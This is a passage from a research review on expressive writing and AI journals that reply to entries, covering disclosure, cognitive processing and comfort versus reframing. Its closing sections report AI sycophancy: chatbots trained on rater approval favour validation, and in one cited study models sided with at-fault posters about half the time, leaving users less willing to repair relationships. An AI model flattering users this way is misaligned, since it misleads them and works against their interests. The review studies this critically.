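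In *Can public versus private disclosure cause greater psychological symptom reduction?*, Macready and Cheung (2011) report two experiments, with 65 and 48 undergraduates, in which students wrote personal life stories under their own names. The researchers then told some students that classmates would read their stories and told the others that classmates would not. Over the following weeks, psychological symptoms fell more in the students who expected readers. In the second experiment, a fall in anxiety and other negative feelings about the disclosure statistically accounted for the whole difference between the groups.

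The best part of the design is that the students heard about the readers only after they had finished writing, so expecting an audience couldn't have changed their stories. But the samples were small. If the groups were split evenly, experiments of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or 0.8, around five times the average benefit of writing itself. Small experiments that do find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it. The role of anxiety also has a more ordinary explanation. People who have just learned that their classmates will read their life story may be nervous, and nervousness usually fades when nothing bad happens.

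If both findings hold up, the kind of reader may explain the difference. A researcher who collects numbered essays can't help the people who wrote them, but a classmate who knows the writer's name can. *Testing a Model of Disclosure Benefits Based on Identifiability of the Discloser* (Chung, 2010) describes a similar theory by Kelly and Macready, who propose that early humans were more likely to survive if they told others about their troubles, because the others might then help. People may therefore have inherited a tendency to feel better after revealing themselves by name to someone who could help them.

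On that theory, an AI is a poor choice of reader, because it can offer advice but can't lend money, look after the children or speak to the manager about a promotion. However, the relief of telling someone evolved long before chatbots existed, so people may also feel it after telling an AI. That relief could then remove one reason to tell someone who can do more for them.

### Is an AI less frightening to tell?

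An AI reader is attractive because people don't expect it to judge them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked almost 1,900 people to recall a recent emotional experience and compare the idea of telling an AI about it with telling a human. Participants expected more emotional support from a human (d = 0.43) but also much more judgement (d = 0.71). Given the choice, about two-thirds preferred to tell the AI. The human was a stranger, though, and far fewer people might choose an AI over a close friend.

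People who chose the AI expected it to be nearly as supportive as a human and far less judgemental. People who chose the human expected no more judgement from a person than from an AI. Each group thought its own choice was more confidential, by about half a standard deviation. The two groups can't both be right about the same AI, so many people were probably guessing, or assuming that the option they preferred was also private. Of the four beliefs that predicted people's choices, confidentiality was the weakest predictor, behind emotional support, judgement and the quality of advice.

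Fear of judgement partly fades once people talk to another person. Some of these people then texted with a human stranger for five minutes, and afterwards they rated humans as much less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02). Someone who tells only an AI avoids the fear but doesn't find out that it was exaggerated.

### What people write when no reply can come

If any reader makes people more guarded, their frankest writing should be the kind that nobody will answer. In *The Words That Can't Be Shared*, Yin and Xiao (2026) studied such writing by interviewing 20 people, 16 of them women, about messages they had written to someone in their lives and never sent. Most had meant to send the message when they started writing, but stopped when they imagined the answer, which might be an argument, a refusal to apologise or indifference.

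One of them felt guilty about losing touch with their grandparents and worried that the grandparents would die before hearing an explanation. Another had grown up in a family that didn't let her show anger or distress, and wrote a furious letter to her ex after a breakup. She was sure he wouldn't care, but after they met again, she decided he would have cried if he had read it.

Eight of the participants then tried nine experimental versions of a notes app, including one meant to make sending impossible and another that burned the message in a digital fire. People described writing more honestly in versions like these, and one said that knowing the words would burn would make them "more brave". They became more cautious when the app made a message permanent or was going to read their words back to them aloud. So people may tone down their writing even when the only audience is themselves.

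Another version returned comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several people found its comments generic, but most liked the reassurance, and one with a background in psychology thought it asked the right questions. A few people's impressions of a prototype, with a researcher on the video call, can't show whether people hold back when they know an AI will respond. A proper test would tell half the writers in advance that a reply was coming, give no replies to the other half, and compare what the two groups wrote.

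The app also couldn't prevent anyone from copying a message and sending it, but people felt safer anyway. An app's design can therefore make people feel that their writing is private, whatever happens to the text. A company could create that feeling with a padlock icon while keeping every entry.

Unless the AI model runs on the writer's own device, a journal entry has to go to a company's computers before the AI can reply. The company's terms determine how long it keeps the text, whether employees may read it, whether the company may train models on it, and whether pressing "delete" removes every copy. Other people could read a paper notebook too, but its owner knows roughly who might open it.

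Storage can affect what people write even if they haven't read the journal's terms. If permanence makes people cautious, someone who suspects that a journal keeps everything may leave out what they most needed to write. Someone who wrongly trusts the journal may write honestly and regret it later.

### Writing as a way into conversation

According to the social integration theory, writing helps because of what people do afterwards. Putting an experience into words makes it easier to talk about, so they talk more with the people around them, who can then offer sympathy and practical help. The relationship may also grow closer. All of this would happen after the 20 minutes of writing, so the theory fits well with Guo's finding that benefits appear after a delay.

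One participant in Yin and Xiao's interviews already uses writing this way. When she is angry with her husband, she goes off for five minutes and types everything he has done wrong into a message she doesn't send. Writing it reminds her why she is with him. When she is calmer, she goes back to the message and works out what she might want to say to him.

But writing doesn't always lead to a conversation, and it may help without one. The person with the grandparents had been going over the same unsent message for years, imagining everything that could go wrong. When Pennebaker and Beall asked for comments four months after their experiment, one student still hadn't discussed the essays with anybody, but reported having managed to "work through the pain instead of trying to block it out" and said it no longer hurt to think about the experience.

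The meta-analyses also offer little support for the theory. If writing worked mainly by improving relationships, relationships should be among the outcomes that improve most. In Frattaroli's data, the average effect on general functioning (which includes social relationships and work) was r = .036, or a d of about 0.07, half the average effect across all outcomes. The theory might still explain why some people benefit, such as those who have someone sympathetic to tell.

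For such people, the most useful reply might be one that encourages them to talk to someone. The writer who missed the promotion mentions that she hasn't told anyone, "not even at home". On the inhibition theory, she has already gained much of the benefit by writing it down, but on the social integration theory the benefit won't begin until she talks to other people, so a good reply would ask whether there is someone at home she would like to tell. A warm, complete and satisfying answer could be worse than none if it leaves her feeling that she has now talked to someone.

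### Does talking to an AI replace talking to people?

Shi and colleagues tested part of this worry in two experiments. People first said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner, mostly at random, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers instructed both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive.

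People who wanted the AI and got it rated their conversations higher than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got the AI found it no more empathic or enjoyable than a human, although they were somewhat more satisfied. People who had wanted the AI liked its replies better than those who hadn't, even though the researchers found no difference in empathy between the replies the two groups received when they scored them with an AI model.

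The researchers assigned the partner but not the preference, and people who preferred the AI already thought better of it, so the result doesn't show that giving people a choice makes an AI more comforting. Ratings from people who have chosen to download an answering journal will probably be too favorable, and they are poor evidence of how it would suit people who would rather talk to a person.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues emphasise AI's appeal, but the groups' original preferences suggest a different interpretation.

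| Conversation partner | Preferred AI before | Preferred AI after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The "before" figures come from adding up the group sizes in the two experiments. Talking to the AI raised the preference for AI by about 2 percentage points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17. These changes are uncertain because the questions before and after differed slightly, but most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people finding the stranger better than they had feared.

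A longer study gives more reason for concern. With OpenAI's help, Shi and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from 981 who stuck to the routine. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

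| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Using an AI every day didn't change people's preferences unless the conversations became personal. The top row is the relevant one for a journal that answers, since journals are personal by design. The ten-point fall in that group's willingness to talk to a human is large for a month of short chats, though nearly three-quarters of them would still choose a human.

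There are two reasons for caution. First, the personal and non-personal groups differed by 11 points in their preference for AI before the month began, which is more than random assignment would usually produce. Perhaps people who disliked the idea of confiding in an AI dropped out when they were told to do it every day. More than 2,500 people had enrolled, so enough of them could have dropped out to produce this gap. The researchers adjusted for the starting preference, but people who drop out can differ in other ways. Second, the researchers recorded what people said they would do and didn't check whether they talked less to their friends.

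Shi and colleagues also looked at the conversations. People whose AI more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to prefer AI at the end of the month. So were people whose AI more often pointed them towards sources of support, which is unlikely to make anyone prefer a chatbot. People in distress probably get more sympathy and more referrals, and may also come to rely more on the AI, whatever it writes. The findings therefore don't show that a less affectionate journal would protect people's friendships.

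The researchers suggest that an AI could encourage users to contact other people when a conversation becomes emotional. This follows directly from the social integration theory, but they did not test it. A trial could give everyone the same journal, include the encouragement for only half of them, and count how many conversations each group had with friends and family over the next month.

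## Cognitive processing: working out causes and meaning

People who get healthier after expressive writing tend to use more words like "because" and "realise" over the days they write. This is the main evidence that writing works by helping people understand what happened to them. But some later studies found no such pattern or the reverse, and a correlation can't show that the understanding caused the improvement.

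Questions from an AI can make it easier to start writing, but it is much less clear that they help people understand more. If the AI also supplies the answers, it may do the part of the work that would have helped the writer.

### Expressing, labelling and explaining

Thinking about an event counts as cognitive processing only if it changes how the person understands the event. Someone who goes over a missed promotion every night and always reaches the same conclusion isn't processing it in this sense.

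Expressing an emotion and labeling one are both easy to mistake for cognitive processing. "I could scream" expresses an emotion, and "It's more humiliation than anger" labels one. Only the writer who says "I'm humiliated because I'd already started acting like the boss" shows any cognitive processing, by explaining where the emotion came from.

Labelling may help by itself. *Writing content predicts benefit from written expressive disclosure* (Niles, Haltom and colleagues, 2015) describes research in which people who labelled the content of distressing pictures, without having to work out why the pictures were upsetting, felt less distress than people who only looked at them.

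Pennebaker describes an experiment that tried to separate expressing an experience from putting it into words. For ten minutes a day over three days, some students expressed a traumatic experience through bodily movement, others did so through movement and then writing, and a control group did prescribed exercises. Both expression groups said they felt happier and mentally healthier in the following months, but only the students who also wrote had better physical health and grades. Pennebaker concluded that people need to translate the experience into language, not just express it. However, no group wrote without moving first, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing alone would have had the same effect. It also doesn't show whether labelling the experience or explaining it helped, since putting something into language can involve both.

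### Counting words

Pennebaker's team first looked for signs of understanding by asking judges to read the essays. The judges thought the people who had benefited wrote essays that were "smarter", "more thoughtful" and more emotional, but they didn't agree with each other very well. In 1991 the team replaced them with a computer program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Other judges had sorted about 2,000 words and word stems into several dozen categories, including causal words ("because", "reason") and insight words ("understand", "realise"). Researchers often call these two categories cognitive words. The program calculates what share of an essay they make up:

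share of cognitive words = 100 × (causal words + insight words) / all words

Suppose the woman who missed the promotion writes on four days. Here is an invented extract from the first day:

> Colin got the job. The news came in a group email and I hid in the car. I know everyone was watching. Six years wasted.

And here is one from the last:

> I think I stayed quiet in the spring because I hate begging. Now I realise nobody knew I wanted the job. That hurts, but less.

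Each extract has 25 words. The first has one cognitive word ("know"), or 4%. The second has four ("think", "because", "realise" and "knew"), or 16%. The theory predicts a rise like this in people who go on to improve. The share changes much less in real essays, which are longer. In a 25-word extract, a single "because" adds four percentage points.

The count is a crude measure of understanding. "I think he despises me because I'm worthless" scores 25%, higher than either extract, but it doesn't show progress. "It hit me on the train. Nobody had ever heard me ask" describes the same discovery as the last day's entry but scores zero.

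The program also miscategorizes words. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant checked some of its categories by hand in eight users' online posts. In the worst cases, about half the words it had put in a category didn't belong there, and it had missed more than half of those that did. The error rates for causal and insight words in personal essays could be higher or lower.

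### The six-study analysis

In 1997, Pennebaker, Mayne and Francis ran the program on essays from six writing studies and found three features that predicted better physical health. People who used more positive emotion words did better, and people who used a moderate number of negative ones did better than those who used very many or very few. The third feature, which Pennebaker considers the most important, was a rise in causal and insight words over the days of writing. Smyth and two colleagues add that people who got better grades or found jobs after writing showed the same pattern, and that they had started out using relatively few such words.

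The low starting point suggests that people were working something out as they wrote. Someone whose first entry is already full of explanations may have worked it out earlier, perhaps in conversation, and have little left to gain. But the program counts words in dozens of categories, so some of the links with health could be due to chance. Later studies that chose the cognitive words in advance are a better test.

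### The heart attack trial

Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014) ran one of these later studies, *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, with 121 patients at a large teaching hospital who had just had a heart attack. The patients wrote at home for 20 minutes on three consecutive days. Half, chosen at random, wrote about their deepest thoughts and feelings about the heart attack, and the other half described their daily activities in the year before it. Three months later, 89 patients were still taking part.

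At that point the expressive writers reported a better quality of life than the control group (d = 0.42). Expressive writing had no effect on depression or anxiety, which fell in both groups. Among the expressive writers, quality of life improved more in patients whose use of cognitive words (r = .32) or positive emotion words (r = .37) rose more between the first and third sessions.

These are modest correlations from 41 people. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the rise in cognitive words accounts for about 10% of the differences in improvement. With so few patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to .57.

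The main result is also uncertain. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz report that the writers gained 1.15 points on a seven-point scale, more than twice the half-point change that heart patients would notice. But the average for both groups together rose by 1.17 points, from 4.39 to 5.56. If both figures are right, the control patients gained at least as much as the writers, which conflicts with the finding that the writers improved more. Most of the gain was probably ordinary recovery from a heart attack.

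### Why mediation doesn't prove cause

The trial's title claims that changes in language "mediate" the benefits, meaning that writing changed the language and that this change, or the thinking behind it, improved quality of life. Researchers usually test such a claim with two equations:

rise in cognitive words = a × group + other influences

improvement = b × rise in cognitive words + c × group + other influences

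Here "group" is 1 for expressive writers and 0 for the control group. The benefit that comes through language is a × b, and c is the effect of writing by other routes. If expressive writing raises the share of cognitive words by two points (a = 2), and each point goes with 0.1 units more improvement (b = 0.1), then 0.2 units of improvement come through language.

Hevey and Wilczkiewicz correlated language with improvement only among the expressive writers. Their result bears on whether language is related to improvement, but not on whether expressive writing changes language, because they didn't check whether the control group's use of cognitive words rose too.

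Even a complete analysis would have a problem with b, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote expressively, but not whose language changed. A patient who was recovering quickly might have had more energy to reflect, and would have reported a better quality of life anyway. Feeling better may also make it easier to see an event differently, so the improvement may have caused the change in language.

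Other studies have found mixed effects of writing on word use. One study in the review *Expressive writing as a therapeutic intervention for people with advanced disease* found that cognitive words increased among expressive writers. But in *Write and Let Go*, a study of an online writing programme, 85 students did four writing tasks, and cognitive words stayed between 21% and 22% of their writing throughout. (These percentages are higher than those for causal and insight words alone because the word-counting software uses a broad "cognitive processing" category.) The instructions differed for each task, which may have hidden a rise.

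In *Effects of expressive writing and use of cognitive words on meaning making*, Zheng, Lu and Gan (2019) randomly assigned 52 students in Beijing to write for 20 minutes about a trauma or an ordinary day. The trauma writers did not use significantly more causal and insight words, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Students who used more of these words felt that their lives had more meaning. Zheng and colleagues found no sign that this link depended on the topic, so using these words may depend more on the kind of person writing than on working through a trauma.

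The evidence on b is just as mixed. In a pilot study, *Expressive writing for high-risk drug dependent patients in a primary care clinic*, patients whose use of cognitive words increased most became more depressed (r = .59). The sample was only 12 to 14 people, judging by which correlations reached significance, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory, but the studies that support the theory are small too.

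Instead of using word counts, which are crude, Niles and colleagues had 200 essays by 50 people coded by trained readers. Writers who found more meaning in a stressful event were more anxious three months later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial anxiety. "Meaning" here meant a greater appreciation of life and its fragility, which is different from working out why something happened. Dwelling on life's fragility could plausibly make someone anxious, but the people who were going to stay anxious may instead have searched hardest for meaning.

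Another test of the theory is whether writing changes how people feel about the event they wrote about or just makes them feel better in general. In *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* (Stapleton, Zhang and Berman, 2021), 80 students wrote for 20 minutes about one of their two most distressing experiences, chosen at random. Afterwards they felt stronger and less upset about that experience than about the other one, and tried less to avoid thinking about it. Unwanted thoughts about the two experiences did not differ reliably. Better understanding would produce benefits tied to one event, but so would exposure, and so might expectation, because the students knew which event they had written about. Stapleton and colleagues consider cognitive processing and emotional release among the least supported explanations.

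### Writing, talking and thinking

If people only needed to work things out, they could do it in their heads. Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Writing, Talking, and Thinking About Life's Triumphs and Defeats*, tested this by randomly assigning 60 students to write about their worst experience, talk about it into a tape recorder, or think about it privately. Each did this for 15 minutes a day on three consecutive days. Another 36 students did nothing. Four weeks later, the groups' averages were as follows, adjusted for where they had started:

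| Group | Students | Life satisfaction (1–7) | Mental health (0–100) | Physical symptoms (1–6, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 20 | 4.81 | 76.0 | 1.31 |
| Talking | 19 | 4.76 | 79.2 | 1.36 |
| Thinking | 21 | 4.25 | 70.7 | 1.54 |
| No task | 36 | 4.67 | 75.0 | 1.62 |

The clearest result of this experiment, which people often cite as evidence for writing, is that the thinkers were less satisfied with life than every other group. Writers and talkers were no more satisfied than students who had done nothing, and their mental health was not reliably better, but they reported fewer physical symptoms.

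Lyubomirsky and colleagues suggest that language imposes some order on thoughts that might otherwise keep repeating. They also coded the essays for how much each writer analysed the experience and how much they replayed it. Analysis increased over the three days, and the students who analysed more had better mental health (r = .55) and overall health (r = .58) four weeks later. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 writers. The same pattern did not appear among the talkers, who benefited about as much, which the researchers attribute to technical and coding problems with the recordings.

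A simpler explanation is that the thinkers' minds wandered. They reported spending only 5 to 10 of the 15 minutes on the task, while the writers reported 10 to 15. Adjusting for this did not weaken the results, but people may misjudge how long they were distracted.

The participants who talked had no listener and were told to think out loud as if talking to themselves, so their results suggest that a spoken journal can work as well as a written one even when no one replies.

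For happy events the results went the other way. In a second experiment, students who thought about their happiest experience ended up more satisfied with life than those who wrote or talked about it. In a third, Lyubomirsky and colleagues told some students to replay one of their happiest days and others to analyse it, with questions such as "In what ways could this happy event be viewed differently?" Students who wrote about the day, especially those who analysed it, ended up with lower well-being than those who replayed it in their heads. Unusually, the researchers assigned the analysis at random, so this experiment provides better evidence about cause than any of the word counts. It would therefore be a mistake for an answering journal to ask why after every entry. A writer who has just been promoted, for example, may be better off without a question about how it happened.

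### What a question from an AI adds

*Actor's Note* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful tests of AI questions in a journal. It studied 29 Korean actors who were rehearsing a role and kept a diary in their character's voice, which is an acting exercise. All wrote without help for two days, then spent six days with AI questions and six without, in random order. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the script, the role and the stage of rehearsal to suggest three questions at a time, such as "What small habits reveal your personality?" The actors could pick one, edit it or ignore them all.

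The actors produced 371 entries, 159 of them with AI questions. With the questions, they started writing after an average of 142 seconds instead of 228. These entries were not longer, but they contained 38.5% more first-person pronouns and more emotion words, especially negative ones. In the first six-day period, the actors with questions rated the journaling 1.26 points less burdensome on a seven-point scale and felt more confident about performing the role.

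Much of the difference in burden arose because journaling got harder for the actors without questions. Their burden ratings rose significantly after the first two days, while ratings from the actors with questions fell, but not significantly. One actor said that after about a week of writing alone, "I ran out of ideas and was about to stop". Questions may therefore be most useful for keeping people going. That would matter for expressive writing too, since many women in the postpartum trial didn't finish three short sessions.

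These were actors developing a character, though, not people in distress, and the "I" in their diaries usually referred to the character. The AI also addressed them as the character ("you"), which invites answers that begin with "I", so the extra pronouns are weak evidence of deeper self-reflection. Kang and colleagues treated the entries as independent even though the same 29 people wrote all of them, which makes the language differences look more certain than they are.

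Most importantly, the actors' understanding of their characters did not improve significantly more with AI questions. Scores were near the top of the scale by the end, so there may have been little room to improve. But it's a little worrying that confidence rose without a clear gain in understanding. One actor felt relieved whenever the AI asked about something already on their mind, thinking "Ah, I wasn't wrong," so a question can work as validation without any statement of agreement.

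The AI also did not reply to the entries, since it asked its questions before the actors wrote. At least one actor believed the questions had become darker because the AI was analysing her diary, and she wrote every day. As Kang and colleagues describe the system, it used the script and a list of earlier questions but not the diary entries. Merely believing that something is reading their entries may keep some people writing.

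AI questions also make word counts harder to interpret. Almost anyone asked "Why do you think they chose Colin?" will answer with "I think" and "because". The share of cognitive words goes up whether or not the writer has understood anything new, so a company could use that rise to advertise its journal as a source of insight. Researchers who study AI journals will need a better measure. For example, they could ask people to explain the same event before and after using the journal, then have readers who don't know which explanation came first judge whether it has changed.

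### The argument from effort

The main objection to an AI that helps people make sense of their lives is that the writer's own effort may be what produces the benefit. In the six-study analysis, the people who improved gave few explanations at first and more as they went on. If that gradual change is what helps, an AI that explains the missed promotion on the first evening removes the writer's reason to work out an explanation herself. She may agree with the AI's explanation but be unable to use it the next time she is passed over.

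The evidence for this is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. The students who thought privately about their worst experience had no help, and they did worst. Other students, who tried the thinking task for one day, estimated that they spent 46% of the time analysing the experience and the rest replaying it. So effort without structure may do harm, and a good question could supply some structure. An insight from someone else can also help. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* reports in its full title that support offering writers a new interpretation reduced their distress.

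Taking the AI away is a more direct test. If the actors had relied on its questions instead of thinking for themselves, they should have struggled without them. Some did feel lost at first, and one remembered thinking, "What should I do?" But after the groups swapped, the actors who had used the AI first stayed more confident than those who had just started using it. Several said they had picked up its way of questioning, and one caught herself wondering what it would ask about a new audition piece. That looks more like learning than dependence. However, it was only six days, the measure was confidence, and the AI had never given the actors answers to depend on.

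None of these experiments compared an insight people worked out alone with the same insight supplied by an AI. Until one does, with people writing about their own troubles, the argument from effort is a reasonable guess. It favours questions over explanations, but the two differ less than they seem to, because a question can also steer the writer towards an explanation. The promotion writer began with two theories, that she should have spoken up in the spring and that the company had decided long before. An AI that asks "What stopped you from speaking up?" leaves the answer to her but has already picked the theory in which she is to blame. If it asks "What makes you think they had already decided?", it has picked the other. To leave all the work to her, it would have to ask something vaguer, such as "Which of those seems more likely to you now?", and even that assumes one of her two explanations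 is right.

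## Comfort and reframing: what kind of reply aids recovery

If an AI explains an event, the writer may lose the benefit of making sense of it themselves, but experiments with human listeners suggest that hearing another view can help more than sympathy. People who watched a disturbing film and then talked to someone who offered a more hopeful way to see it were less upset when they watched it again two days later. People who received sympathy instead were not less upset at the second viewing, though they felt closer to the listener.

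That is awkward for answering journals. Most people want sympathy, and companies train AI models partly on what people say they like.

### Relief and recovery

Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium, distinguishes two possible effects of talking about an upsetting event. Relief is feeling better for a while because somebody listened and cared. Recovery is a lasting fall in how much the event itself upsets a person. For example, someone who cries to a friend after a burglary and then sleeps well has had relief, but she hasn't recovered if coming home to a dark house still makes her feel sick.

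Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, explain why comfort shouldn't be enough for recovery. In their theory, an event keeps hurting because of the goal it blocked, the belief about the world it contradicted, and the person's original interpretation of it. Recalling the event with the same interpretation brings back the same emotion. Comfort changes none of these, so its effect wears off within hours and the person wants to talk again.

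In the promotion entry, the blocked goal is the team lead job. The contradicted belief may be that six years of good work gets rewarded. The interpretation is unsettled because the writer hasn't decided whether to blame herself or the company.

Most people expect talking to help more than this theory predicts. In *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects*, Zech, Rimé and Nils (2004) report that 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief. They also describe an experiment in which 278 psychology students each interviewed two volunteers who were still upset about a recent event. Some volunteers talked about that event for half an hour. Others talked about a different emotional event or something trivial, or didn't talk at all. Three days later, the upsetting event's emotional impact had fallen by a similar amount in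 every group. But the volunteers who had talked about either emotional event found the session more useful and more relieving.

Psychological debriefing shows the same gap between how people feel about talking and what it does. People who have just been through a disaster or an attack describe it to a group, including what was worst for them. Of six randomised trials that Zech and colleagues cite, two found benefits, two found no difference and two found some harm. In other studies, a large majority of participants called debriefing useful.

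So a high rating for a reply is poor evidence of recovery. The interviews also suggest that asking people what an event means to them isn't enough. In another study of 127 people, interviewers emphasised the facts, the feelings or the meaning of a recent upset, or nothing in particular, and a week later the emphasis had made no difference.

### The film experiment

None of those interviewers offered a new interpretation. Nils and Rimé tested whether doing so helps. They had 89 psychology students each bring someone close to them to the laboratory, usually a friend, otherwise a partner or sibling. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film alone. It contained two teenage girls' accounts of childhood prostitution, scenes of cruelty at livestock markets and footage from Nazi concentration camps.

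Meanwhile, the student read instructions for the five-to-ten-minute conversation that would follow. All the students asked the same questions, such as which part was the most shocking. Half of them, chosen at random, were to comfort the guest by listening and showing sympathy, while the other half stayed detached and showed no empathy.

The researchers also told half of each group to reframe the film. These students pointed out that the footage had done some good by contributing to tougher penalties for sex tourism in Thailand, the closure of the markets and the trials at Nuremberg. They added that people also invent vaccines and help the homeless. The other students gave no opinion.

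Two days later, 81 of the guests watched the film again. The table gives their average ratings of how upset they felt (from 1 to 10) and how much the conversation had benefited them (from 1 to 7).

| What the listener did | Upset after the conversation | Upset after the second viewing | Benefit of the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comforted and reframed | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Comforted only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
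| Reframed only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

Guests whose listener reframed the film were less upset straight after the conversation (6.17 against 7.10; F(1, 85) = 5.73, p < .05). The gap was wider after the second viewing (5.70 against 7.08; F(1, 77) = 7.43, p < .01). Based on the published averages and standard deviations, this later gap is an effect of about d = 0.6, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.05. A separate questionnaire on negative feelings gave a similar result (F(1, 77) = 4.58, p < .05). These guests also took a kinder view of human nature, though their listeners had just argued for that view.

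Comfort made people more upset at first (7.01 versus 6.23; F(1, 85) = 4.09, p < .05) but made no reliable difference two days later. People who received it felt closer to the listener and less lonely right after talking, but these effects were also gone by the second session.

The result fits the theory's account of recovery much better than its account of relief. According to the theory, comfort should reduce distress for a while, but here it raised both measures of distress, though one increase was not quite significant. Comfort did improve the relationship. Guests who received it also felt that the conversation had done them more good, though this difference narrowly missed significance (4.51 against 3.96; p < .10).

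The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that users' ratings are a good way to judge a journal. The guests who received only comfort were the most upset by the second viewing, but they rated their conversations slightly higher than the guests who received only reframing, who were the least upset. That difference in ratings could easily be chance, but reframing clearly affected how upset people were and had no reliable effect on how much they thought the conversation had helped.

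Two details of the instructions limit what the experiment can show about comfort. First, some listeners had to withhold sympathy, which is odd behavior from a close friend, so some of the apparent benefit of comfort for closeness and loneliness may really be harm from coldness. Second, everyone who reframed the film, even the detached listeners, had to insist that the guest's feelings were normal and legitimate, so no guest received reframing without some validation.

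### A listener who disagrees

Nils and Rimé were following up an experiment that Lepore and colleagues had published in 2004. In that experiment, 115 female students in the United States and 146 in Spain watched a dramatisation of a real gang rape on two separate days. After the first viewing, the researchers randomly assigned each woman to talk to a challenging listener, talk to a validating listener, talk alone, or not talk. The listeners worked for the researchers. The challenging listener offered a different and more hopeful way of looking at what the student had seen.

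In both countries, the women with the challenging listener did best emotionally, mentally and physically. Women who talked to the validating listener or to nobody improved only modestly. The validating listener seems to have added little to talking alone, which is the spoken equivalent of writing in a journal that nobody answers.

Films are useful in these experiments because everyone reacts to the same event and the researchers can show it again. But viewers have little to deal with afterwards. A student can accept that some good came of terrible footage and go home, while the woman who missed the promotion still has to work for Colin. Unlike a friend who says that a divorce may be for the best, the reframing listeners in Belgium also had supporting facts that the viewers may not have known, such as the change in Thai law.

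The groups were also small, with about 20 people in each Belgian group by the second viewing, and two days is a short time in which to judge recovery. Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019), in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, say that several later studies confirmed the pattern. They also say that reframing makes people lonelier, which would be a serious drawback, but in the 2012 data they cite, loneliness was almost identical with and without reframing.

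Their review leaves out private writing because it probably works differently. People talking to a listener try to convince them and report the facts, while people writing privately use many more emotion words and seem to be confronting themselves. A journal that replies falls somewhere between talking and private writing, and nobody has repeated the film experiments with one.

### Why comfort usually wins

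People seldom ask for reframing, even if it works better. In an experiment reported in *I hear you (not)* (2018), 187 people recorded a message to an imaginary friend about a time when they had feared losing someone. Beforehand, each read a made-up article claiming that comfort, a different perspective, or simply talking helps upset people. Across all groups, people said they had wanted comfort more than a new perspective (F(1, 184) = 29.09, p < .001). The article praising new perspectives increased its readers' desire for one, so the preference can shift.

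In two further experiments, however, listeners assumed that the speaker mainly wanted comfort, whatever the speaker was seeking. Social rewards also favor comfort. Rimé and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 8,000 Twitter users in which those who offered comfort tended to gain followers, while those who offered new interpretations tended to lose them.

People may have good reasons for wanting comfort first. Just after an upsetting event, they are still attached to the goal they have lost and unwilling to see the event differently. If a listener offers a new interpretation before showing any understanding, it can sound like an instruction to stop complaining. Nils and Rimé suggest comforting people soon after an event and reframing it later, once they are more open to change. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it. Their listeners comforted and reframed in the same few minutes,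 and the combination did no better than detached reframing.

### How training on approval favours validation

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. In the simplest version, people choose the better of two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. If people prefer a sympathetic reply to a challenging one in 60 out of 100 comparisons, the trained model may give the sympathetic kind nearly every time, because training rewards whichever kind scores higher rather than a 60–40 mixture.

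Raters make these choices on the spot, not two days later, when the event has come up again and the challenging reply might have proved more useful. If people can't tell that reframing has helped them, as in the film experiment, then a model can't learn to reframe from their approval.

The result is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its replies less accurate or works against the users' interests. Instructions don't fully solve the problem. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) argue that a model told both to validate users and to challenge their beliefs tends to fall back on validation.

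### Sycophancy in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this is and how it affects people. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may do better or worse.

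The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. The approving AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much the approving replies changed these ratings compared with the disapproving ones.

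| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
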